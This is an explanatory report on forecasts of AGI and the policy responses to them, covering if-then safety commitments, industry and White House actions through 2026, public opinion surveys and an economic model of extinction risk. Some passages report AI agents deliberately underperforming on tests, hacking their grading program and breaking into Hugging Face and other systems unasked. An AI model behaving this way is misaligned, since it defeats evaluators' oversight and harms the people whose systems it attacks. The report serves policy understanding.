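Stronger measures, such as halting the release of a model, are too costly to take without a reason. An if-then commitment ties them to what AI can do instead of to a date. A company or government promises to have specified precautions in place if a model gains a specified dangerous capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons.

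1. Choose a "tripwire", the capability that triggers the promise. In the example, a model crosses it if it could guide someone with a college education but no relevant expertise to a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. State the precautions. The company may release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.
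3. Test each new model. A full trial of the tripwire would be dangerous and slow, so testers mostly set easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails the easier task presumably can't manage the harder one.
4. Leave a buffer. Because tests are imperfect, the precautions start when a model comes near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it.
5. Check the precautions, for example by having an outside team try to get round them.
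6. If they aren't ready, delay releasing the model and, if necessary, stop developing it until they are.

People with opposite forecasts can accept the same promise to take precautions if a model reaches a given capability. Someone who thinks the capability is a year away expects the precautions to start soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than the tests. In 2025 several companies added safeguards as a precaution after a new model set off an early warning or they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold. So such promises work at least some of the time, but the companies could still release their models with those safeguards. That makes this weak evidence that they would accept a long and expensive delay.

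Companies with if-then commitments still need forecasts. Suppose a company needs two years to build security strong enough to protect a model, and tests give six months' warning before the model reaches a tripwire. The company must either start building eighteen months before the warning or stop for eighteen months after the tripwire. To start early, it has to estimate when the capability will arrive. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends this kind of planning, in which a company forecasts its models' abilities and hires enough people to have the precautions ready in time.

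Testing may also fail to give the warning. A model can do badly in a test and then do much better with different instructions or extra tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and have deliberately underperformed in some experiments. Many tests take place just before public release, by which time a company may already have been using the model internally. That could be too late if the danger comes from AI speeding up AI research, which can happen without a public release.

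Another weakness is that companies can move the thresholds. In most frameworks, the company that wants to release the model also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The article proposes that people now honour the promises they would have made then.

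I doubt this is a good general rule. People in 2020 knew much less about which behaviour would be dangerous, and Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many current tests might look misguided after a year or two of learning. A company that learns something new should be able to change its threshold. But a company under commercial pressure can usually find a plausible reason to raise one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or merely wants to release its model, which is a strong argument for letting independent auditors or regulators approve the change.

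The responses promised in if-then commitments also vary widely. In the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compared in February, OpenAI's highest level required it to halt further development until its safeguards met a stated standard. NVIDIA's highest level required a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, but not a halt.

A company that keeps its promise may also fall behind a competitor that never made any. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests an escape clause that lets a company abandon its commitment if a rival that ignores such commitments is close to building a more capable model. This protects careful companies but allows one reckless company to release all the others from their promises. Anthropic loosened its own commitments in 2026. GovAI judged that, on balance, admitting competitive constraints was better than keeping promises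 a company wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough and thought that regulation, and probably international agreements, would have to follow.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the idea to governments. States would agree on the precautions now, and the agreement would take effect only when AI reached a stated danger level. The article argues that a breakthrough could bring AGI within a few months of training, leaving no time to start negotiating. A conditional treaty might be easier to sign, because countries would give up little until it took effect. They would still have to agree on the tests and trust one another's results, and the country closest to the danger level would have the most to gain from disputing them.

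If-then commitments suit dangers that a company can prevent by holding back or securing a particular model. They are less useful for harm that builds up through many small events, such as a loss of trust in what people read. Governments will probably have to notice that kind of harm and respond as it develops.

### Plans that move the date

Policy can affect how soon AGI arrives, though the planning rule has so far treated the date as something people can prepare for but not change. A licensing law or a shortage of chips might delay AGI, and public subsidies might speed it up. Even a warning can speed it up, by persuading a government that AGI would be powerful enough to be worth racing for.

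In the foundation's example, suppose a new law shifts 20 percentage points of the near forecast from the first five years to the following ten, so the probabilities become 30%, 50% and 20%. The safeguard's value falls from 3.8 to 3.0, and the treaty's rises from 2.7 to 3.7. The treaty is now the better plan, because the law makes it more likely that there will be time to negotiate it. A planner therefore has to use the probabilities that would apply if the law passed, and count the losses from the delay itself separately.

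Ord uses the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China to show how a policy suited to short timelines can backfire if AGI comes later. The restrictions may hold China back for some years, which helps the United States if AGI comes soon. But they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had thirteen years to do so. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when drafting the restrictions but was focused on shorter timelines.

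## How have governments and companies used the forecasts?

The American chip restrictions are an unusually clear case of officials acting on a view of when powerful AI would arrive. In most other episodes since 2023, people made vaguer claims about timing, and other events could also explain what they did next.

### Warnings without a date

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, gave no date for AGI. They argued that AI was already starting to compete with people at general tasks and that companies were racing to build systems nobody could reliably control. No leading company paused, and Musk launched xAI that July.

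The extinction statement in May gave no date either. In November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They called the rate of change "rapid and uncertain" but made no forecast. Even so, Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and the governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*.

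Forecasts of AGI were moving earlier at the time, but the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably explain both that shift and the summit. US policy is better evidence of whether forecasts influence governments. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Most well-known forecasts then moved earlier, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the election clearly mattered more than the forecasts.

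In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down now but thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### "Effectively proven wrong"

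OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Within days David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that people who feared a rapid take-off had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading companies' models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He called predictions of catastrophic job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

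Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Zvi (2025) replied in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* that this was reasonable only if "imminent" meant within the next six months or perhaps a year. He compared the claim to announcing in 1911 that the danger of a great war had passed because none had come since 1906, when people were told the risk was growing.

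Sacks's evidence showed how close the companies were to one another, which is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because five closely matched companies could all reach it within a few months. He also admitted that the situation might change. Krishnan's claim needed much stronger support, because one underwhelming model is too little evidence to rule out AGI within several years, and GPT-5 was roughly on the existing trend.

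Zvi also quotes Greenblatt, who thinks it makes little practical difference whether someone's median forecast is six years away or fifteen. In his view, plans should change if the chance of a very early arrival changes a lot, for example if the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%. To justify relaxing, the two officials would have had to show that the chance of a very early arrival was tiny.

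Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would adopt the story of an AI slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI. But the administration had already published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, in July, before GPT-5 came out, so the disappointing release gave officials a new argument for an existing policy. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race with China. He could believe this and still think AGI is overhyped, since a country can gain a great deal from leading in ordinary AI.

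### Later dates and a dropped pledge

That same winter, press coverage of the *AI 2027* team's later median dates gave many readers the impression that the team was backing down, but by April the medians had moved earlier again. A government that adjusted its policy to each revision would have slowed its work in January and sped it up in April.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering, which means the company loosened its pledge while expecting the kind of progress the pledge was meant for.

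When AGI is expected soon, a promise to stop developing it even if others continue becomes more important but harder to keep.

### The calls to slow down

By June 2026 Amodei was worried that politics could not keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

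In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement said the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, so that the world would have "the option to buy time". It did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

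The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents attacked the site without being asked to, and also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI reported more incidents.

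By September the warnings were much stronger. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two days later Amodei published his essay, which gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents might do in large numbers.

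Amodei's proposal would let training continue, but companies would take long enough over each model to make it safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

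Altman and Musk both backed him. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Trump rejected the idea outright. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump saw AI as a contest with China that called for minimal regulation, and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

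### From the White House accord to December

On 29 September Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to check on the people running the controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

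Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name isn't a forecast. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, so it would be due around the start of February 2027. At a technology event in San Francisco that week, investors and founders were delighted with the hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

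The politics shifted again in November, when Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and Anthropic went public in the largest stock market listing in history. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and powers to hold back models that outgrow their safeguards. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

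Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and security, and began a trial of a 14-day waiting period. That is less than a quarter of the shorter of the two waits that Amodei wants the law to require.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding, even if its builders had aligned it perfectly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts thought Amodei's plan would still allow the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent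 AI.

The administration kept to its accord. The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These are the first deadlines outsiders can use to judge the accord.

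### Did the forecasts or the incidents move policy?

People inside AI companies were already asking for more control over AI development, because of how fast it was moving, before the Hugging Face attack became public. Amodei wrote his June essay before the attack. *The Economist* covered Hassabis's proposal for a standards body to test leading models across the industry on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, bases its argument on the coming automation of AI research and mentions no incident.

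Amodei's September argument depends on both the forecast and the incident. The attack did little damage, so by itself it might justify only better security at OpenAI. Amodei treats it as a warning because he expects much stronger agents soon. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who doesn't share that expectation has much less reason to slow the whole industry.

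Pistillo and colleagues similarly combine the two kinds of evidence. They cite the incidents to show that companies can't guarantee their agents' behaviour, and the companies' own dates of 2027–2028 to show how soon those agents might be running AI research without people. But they argue that the danger doesn't depend on reaching that point, because AI agents already do much of the work and people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. They want companies to report to the government on how much of this research they have handed over to agents, which would be useful even if full automation comes later than forecast.

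The government seems to have responded mainly to the incidents. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that the run of incidents that began with Hugging Face increased concern in Washington, though voters were also worried about their jobs. The accord's text also suggests that the incidents shaped the response. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the companies' promise to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which closely describes what the agents had done. None of the reported terms limits how fast the companies may improve their models.

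The sharpest change in the forecasts also came too late to explain the accord. METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November, five weeks after the signing, and the AI Futures Project revised its dates in response. New safety laws became more likely that month, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* attributes this to the Democratic victories and to growing public concern about security and the economy.

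The speed of AI progress may have had more influence on Anthropic's decision to delay training. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that the decision was not prompted by a safety incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. His statement isn't conclusive, since the head of a newly listed company has good reason to reassure investors about safety incidents, but it fits what he had been writing since June.

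On this evidence, faster progress and the shorter forecasts that came with it changed the minds of some company leaders and many of their employees. Incidents and an election influenced the government more than either did.

### Slow down, race or wait

The case for racing China starts from the same premise as the case for slowing down. If AGI is close and will give its owner great power, a rival that builds it first could do lasting harm. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* in October. His argument, like Amodei's, would be weaker if AGI were decades away, because a country that fell six months behind would have time to catch up.

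Amodei accepts part of the race argument. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, and he supports three bills that would tighten export controls on advanced chips and related technology. But his plan seems unlikely to preserve the American lead. He wants an extra year or two, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is only six to seven months behind. If American companies lost a year and Chinese companies lost no time, China would end up about half a year ahead.

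ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that Chinese companies would lose time too, because they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. Without this "drafting", as ChinaTalk calls it, China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about seven months more than it is now. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from, and the gap might barely change.

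The article concludes that limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying public releases would put the lead at less risk but would do less about the danger that worries Amodei, since companies could keep improving their models internally. The estimates are uncertain, and they depend on Chinese companies not finding other ways to advance once they have less to copy. They still weaken the common assumption that China gains a month on the United States for every month American companies delay.

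Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting in 2025 noted that American companies emphasise breakthroughs at the frontier, while China puts more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries. They cautioned against saying that the United States and China are in a simple race to AGI. They warned that the two countries' different paths could make miscalculation more likely, because each side discloses little, both rely heavily on critical supply chains and AI is increasingly entering military systems.

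Hassabis draws a third conclusion from a near date, which is that people should understand the technology better before writing rules for it. This is one side of the evidence dilemma. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years but also said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to The Free Press Journal (2026). He still supported some oversight. He had proposed the standards body in July, and he reportedly warned that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. These views are compatible because a testing body can change its methods faster than a legislature can change a law. But if his forecast is right, a government that waits two years to understand AGI could still be drafting its first rules when AGI arrives.

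Knowing when AGI will arrive therefore can't settle which policy is best. Amodei and Clayton disagree mainly about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than losing the lead to China, and whether a slowdown would make America lose that lead.

### Who gains from talk of imminent AGI?

A company that says it will soon be able to automate most work has a reason to want people to believe it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors it could eventually compete for $30 trillion in revenue. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast its competitors may develop AI.

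A shared speed limit could suit the leading company. If every company must wait 90 days between models, the leader stays ahead, and a rich company can bear the cost of complying with new rules more easily than a start-up can. Amodei's theory that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practices also works best when Anthropic is ahead, though he acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

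Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is also asking for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own models, which would be odd if he only wanted to sell more of them. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Zvi thought the prediction was wrong, but he could not see how such hype would benefit Anthropic unless Amodei believed it.

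A six-week delay is still a small sacrifice for a company that had just completed a record stock market listing. Accepting a long delay that its rivals don't share would be a harder test for Anthropic. Amodei may be sincere and also stand to profit.

People who play down the danger have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advises Trump on AI. The investors who cheered the accord in San Francisco would lose money if strict rules delayed their companies' products. Some warnings also come from people without shares to sell. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

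A company's financial motive is a reason to check its forecast against outside evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The motive is a stronger objection when companies propose the rules. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, and if AGI is two years away, it matters even more who chooses, pays and can overrule the evaluators.

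## What does the public expect, and does an earlier date change what it wants?

Many Americans already expect AGI soon, and in an experiment, giving people different dates for its arrival had almost no effect on the policies they wanted. Some people who think AGI is close hope that saying so will make voters demand protection, but they assume that the public expects AGI much later than they do and that an earlier date would change which policies it supports.

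### What lay people forecast

Americans already expected advanced AI to arrive soon before ChatGPT was released. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a report from January 2019, the US public gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given it the same chance of arriving by 2061. The two groups were given different definitions, but a 2017 pilot survey that gave lay people a definition from the researchers' survey got similar results.

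The Sentience Institute, a think tank, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that, according to the survey, the public expects general intelligence, human-like AI and superintelligence within two to five years. In 2023 the median was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

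It is hard to know what those respondents had in mind, because the survey didn't define any of the three terms. Of the people surveyed, 34% thought AGI already existed, and nearly a quarter thought superintelligence did. Anyone who took "AGI" to mean the chatbots they had already used would have had no reason to give a distant date.

Of Americans polled by Public First, 55% expected AI with a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same as the 56% a year earlier. The median is therefore in the late 2030s, about ten years later than the AIMS median for a milestone with nearly the same name.

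Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, found far more doubt in Sweden. Between June and October 2024 they surveyed 1,026 adults, about a quarter of the random sample they had invited. They asked whether AI would ever lead to each of six developments, and then asked those who said yes when it would happen. The answers for four of the six were:

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
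|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

Among respondents who thought AI would ever do all jobs, nearly half expected it within ten years, and the median answer was 11 to 15 years. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that respondents put AGI more than 20 years away. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to give slightly later dates for superintelligence.

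More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do every job as well as a person. This is odd, because an AI that could outwit humanity could presumably do most human jobs. The wording of the question about jobs may explain the result. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that it resembles the question about occupations in the AI Impacts surveys, for which AI researchers also give much later dates.

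In the United States, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found very few people who thought that expert-level or superhuman AI would never be developed. The two surveys differ in country, year and wording, so the gap can't be attributed to national character. People in the Swedish survey also had to choose between "will" and "will not" before they could name a date, which probably encouraged doubters to say a development would never happen.

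The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public and its experts in spring 2026, and this time everyone forecast the same precisely defined milestone. The median member of the public gave AI even odds of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2037, while the median expert said 2030. The public also expected AI to reach three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed three hours on METR's chart on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

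If task lengths grew from three hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2037, they would be doubling once every seven years or more, when they had recently been doubling every few months. Even allowing for the separate questions, few people can have meant to predict such a sudden slowdown. Most had probably never seen the benchmark before and chose numbers that sounded reasonable.

### Early AGI and modest effects

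*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares the general public with economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and highly accurate forecasters. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The same respondents expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and the share of people working or looking for work to fall only slightly, in line with demographic change. The public therefore shares the other groups' expectation of much better AI and a fairly normal economy.

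These expectations are compatible if businesses adopt AI slowly. Many Americans also seem to regard AI as one more new technology. In a YouGov poll (2026), 54% agreed with Sam Altman's statement that AI will change jobs as new technologies always have. The public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 at 7.25 on Nate Silver's scale, closer to credit cards than to electricity. They had rated it 7.18 nine months earlier, so their view hardly changed during a period of rapid progress.

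Some people may also expect modest effects because they think human-level AI already exists. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) reports that 33% of Americans thought AI was better than people at questions requiring complex reasoning, and 28% thought it was worse. Someone who believes AI already reasons better than people, and who still has the same job, may not find further improvement very threatening.

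But people give gloomier answers when pollsters ask about jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that US workers, on average, put the chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years at 20%. If their estimates were accurate, about one worker in five would lose a job to AI in that time.

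Such losses could leave the size of the workforce almost unchanged if most people found other work, and a very worried minority can raise an average. Still, the answers are hard to combine into one coherent forecast. Many respondents have probably never tried to reconcile their views about AI, their own job and the national economy.

### The Menon and Zhang experiment

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date changes people's views. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten many kinds of jobs, including those of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One of these groups read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The control group read no date.

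Participants then estimated when machines would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated how worried they were about losing work and how much they supported several policies. These included limits on automation, job retraining, more funding for AI research and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

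UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the increase in concern as modest and says readers expected automation somewhat sooner. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The article also says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result or with the abstract.

Menon and Zhang based the study on construal level theory, which holds that people tend to think about distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail, so a threat two years away should feel more real than one 36 years away. Their experiment provided little evidence that a nearer threat makes people want more protection. They note that earlier research on other risks also found that making a danger feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it.

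The researchers suggest that 2060 may have worried people more because it was more believable. That is plausible, since the 2026 group had to accept that AI would threaten the jobs of teachers and nurses within about two years. But the study didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. The effect was significant for 2060 and not for 2026, but this doesn't prove that the two dates had different effects, because both results could be close to the threshold for significance.

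Another possibility is that the early date wasn't news. The median American in the 2023 AIMS survey already expected AGI in two years, so reading that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 could not have changed that person's forecast much.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be:

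1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 610 + 0.25 ÷ 610) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

If the date had raised support from 50% to 54%, the study could therefore easily have missed the change. This is only a rough guide, because ratings on a scale can pick up smaller differences than a yes-or-no question. Still, the study is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. In an experiment by Arntz and Blesse, reading scientifically grounded information about automation's likely effects on employment reduced people's concerns overall, but it raised or lowered their demand for policy depending on what they had believed before.

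Information about a person's own job may have a stronger effect than a date. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told US workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, and this did change the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. Workers can apply that number to their own lives more easily than a forecast of when AI will threaten many kinds of work.

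Menon and Zhang's results are weak evidence of what people want done about existential risk, because their text described a threat to jobs. Someone who doesn't want a basic income any sooner might still want strict limits on a system that could escape human control. Participants also read a single short text and answered straight away, whereas a real change in expert opinion would reach them through months of news. And they answered in March 2024, more than two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of leading AI companies asked for limits on their own industry.

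### Do people want AI to slow down?

Many Americans already wanted slower AI development in 2023. In that year's AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than people. Some of this support was shallow. 71% said yes when asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% said yes when asked whether they opposed it. These figures total 108%, so some people were probably agreeing with whichever statement they saw.

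By May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was progressing too quickly, and 51% said it was developing faster than they had expected (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% had called the pace too fast, so this view may have become much more common. But the polls differed in their samples and wording, and either difference can shift results as much as several years of events can.

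Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to two groups of Americans in late 2024 to measure how much the choice of sample affects the results. In their nationally representative sample, 66% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 57% among users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. This nine-point gap is larger than the rise in support from 58% to 66% between the 2021 and 2024 surveys.

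Polls that repeat the same questions are better evidence of change. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. Many forecasters had moved their AGI dates earlier during part of those two years, so public attitudes don't simply follow expert timelines.

The wish for slower progress doesn't depend on a belief in extinction either. In YouGov's poll from around the start of June, only 22% agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. Far more people, 71%, thought AI was moving too quickly, so many of them must have had other worries.

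Government action on AI has broad support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. In the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work and substantial demand for government involvement, although people knew little about the technology. They note that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue.

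But it is easy to agree with a pollster, and very few Americans named technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The March and May 2026 polls on AI's speed were taken before the Hugging Face attack, so we can't tell from them whether the summer's incidents made people care more. Campaigners may find it harder to get people to vote on the issue than to persuade them that AI should slow down.

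The public may be more surprised by AI companies' aims than by their timelines. In Public First's poll, 44% of Americans said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence, and only 23% thought trying to create it was a good idea.

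## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Polls show that many people want AI to slow down, but pollsters rarely ask how large a risk of extinction people would accept in exchange for cures and much higher incomes. A few economists have tried to calculate an answer. They imagine a "social planner" who chooses on everyone's behalf by adding up people's wellbeing and multiplying it by the chance that they survive. This planner accepts anything from almost no risk to more than 90%, depending mostly on three assumptions: how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives, how much a year of life is worth, and whether AI would also help people live longer.

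### Forty years of growth for a one-in-three risk

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts with a very simple model. AI makes consumption per person grow by g a year for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a risk d of killing everyone. A planner chooses the number of years of use, T. To simplify further, Jones assumes that people face the whole risk on the first day, and that the survivors immediately get the higher consumption and keep it forever. The chance of survival is exp(−dT), and survivors' consumption is exp(gT) times today's.

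The planner also has to compare being richer with being alive. Jones gives death a value of zero and uses a typical American estimate for the value of life, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. He puts the average American's consumption at about $40,000 a year, so v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, is roughly six.

Suppose that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, which means that every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. After T years of AI, wellbeing is v + gT, and the planner maximises:

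exp(−dT) × (v + gT)

One more year of AI adds g to the survivors' wellbeing, but it also brings a risk d of losing all the wellbeing they would have had. The planner stops when the two are equal:

g = d × (v + gT), so T = 1/d − v/g

With an extinction risk of 1% a year, growth of 10% a year and v = 6, T is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises about 55-fold (exp(4) ≈ 55) and the chance of survival is 67% (exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.67), so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

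The planner gains surprisingly little from this gamble. Expected wellbeing is 6 without AI and 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 with forty years of AI, an improvement of about 12%. Stopping after twenty years would give nearly four-fifths of that improvement, with an 18% risk of extinction.

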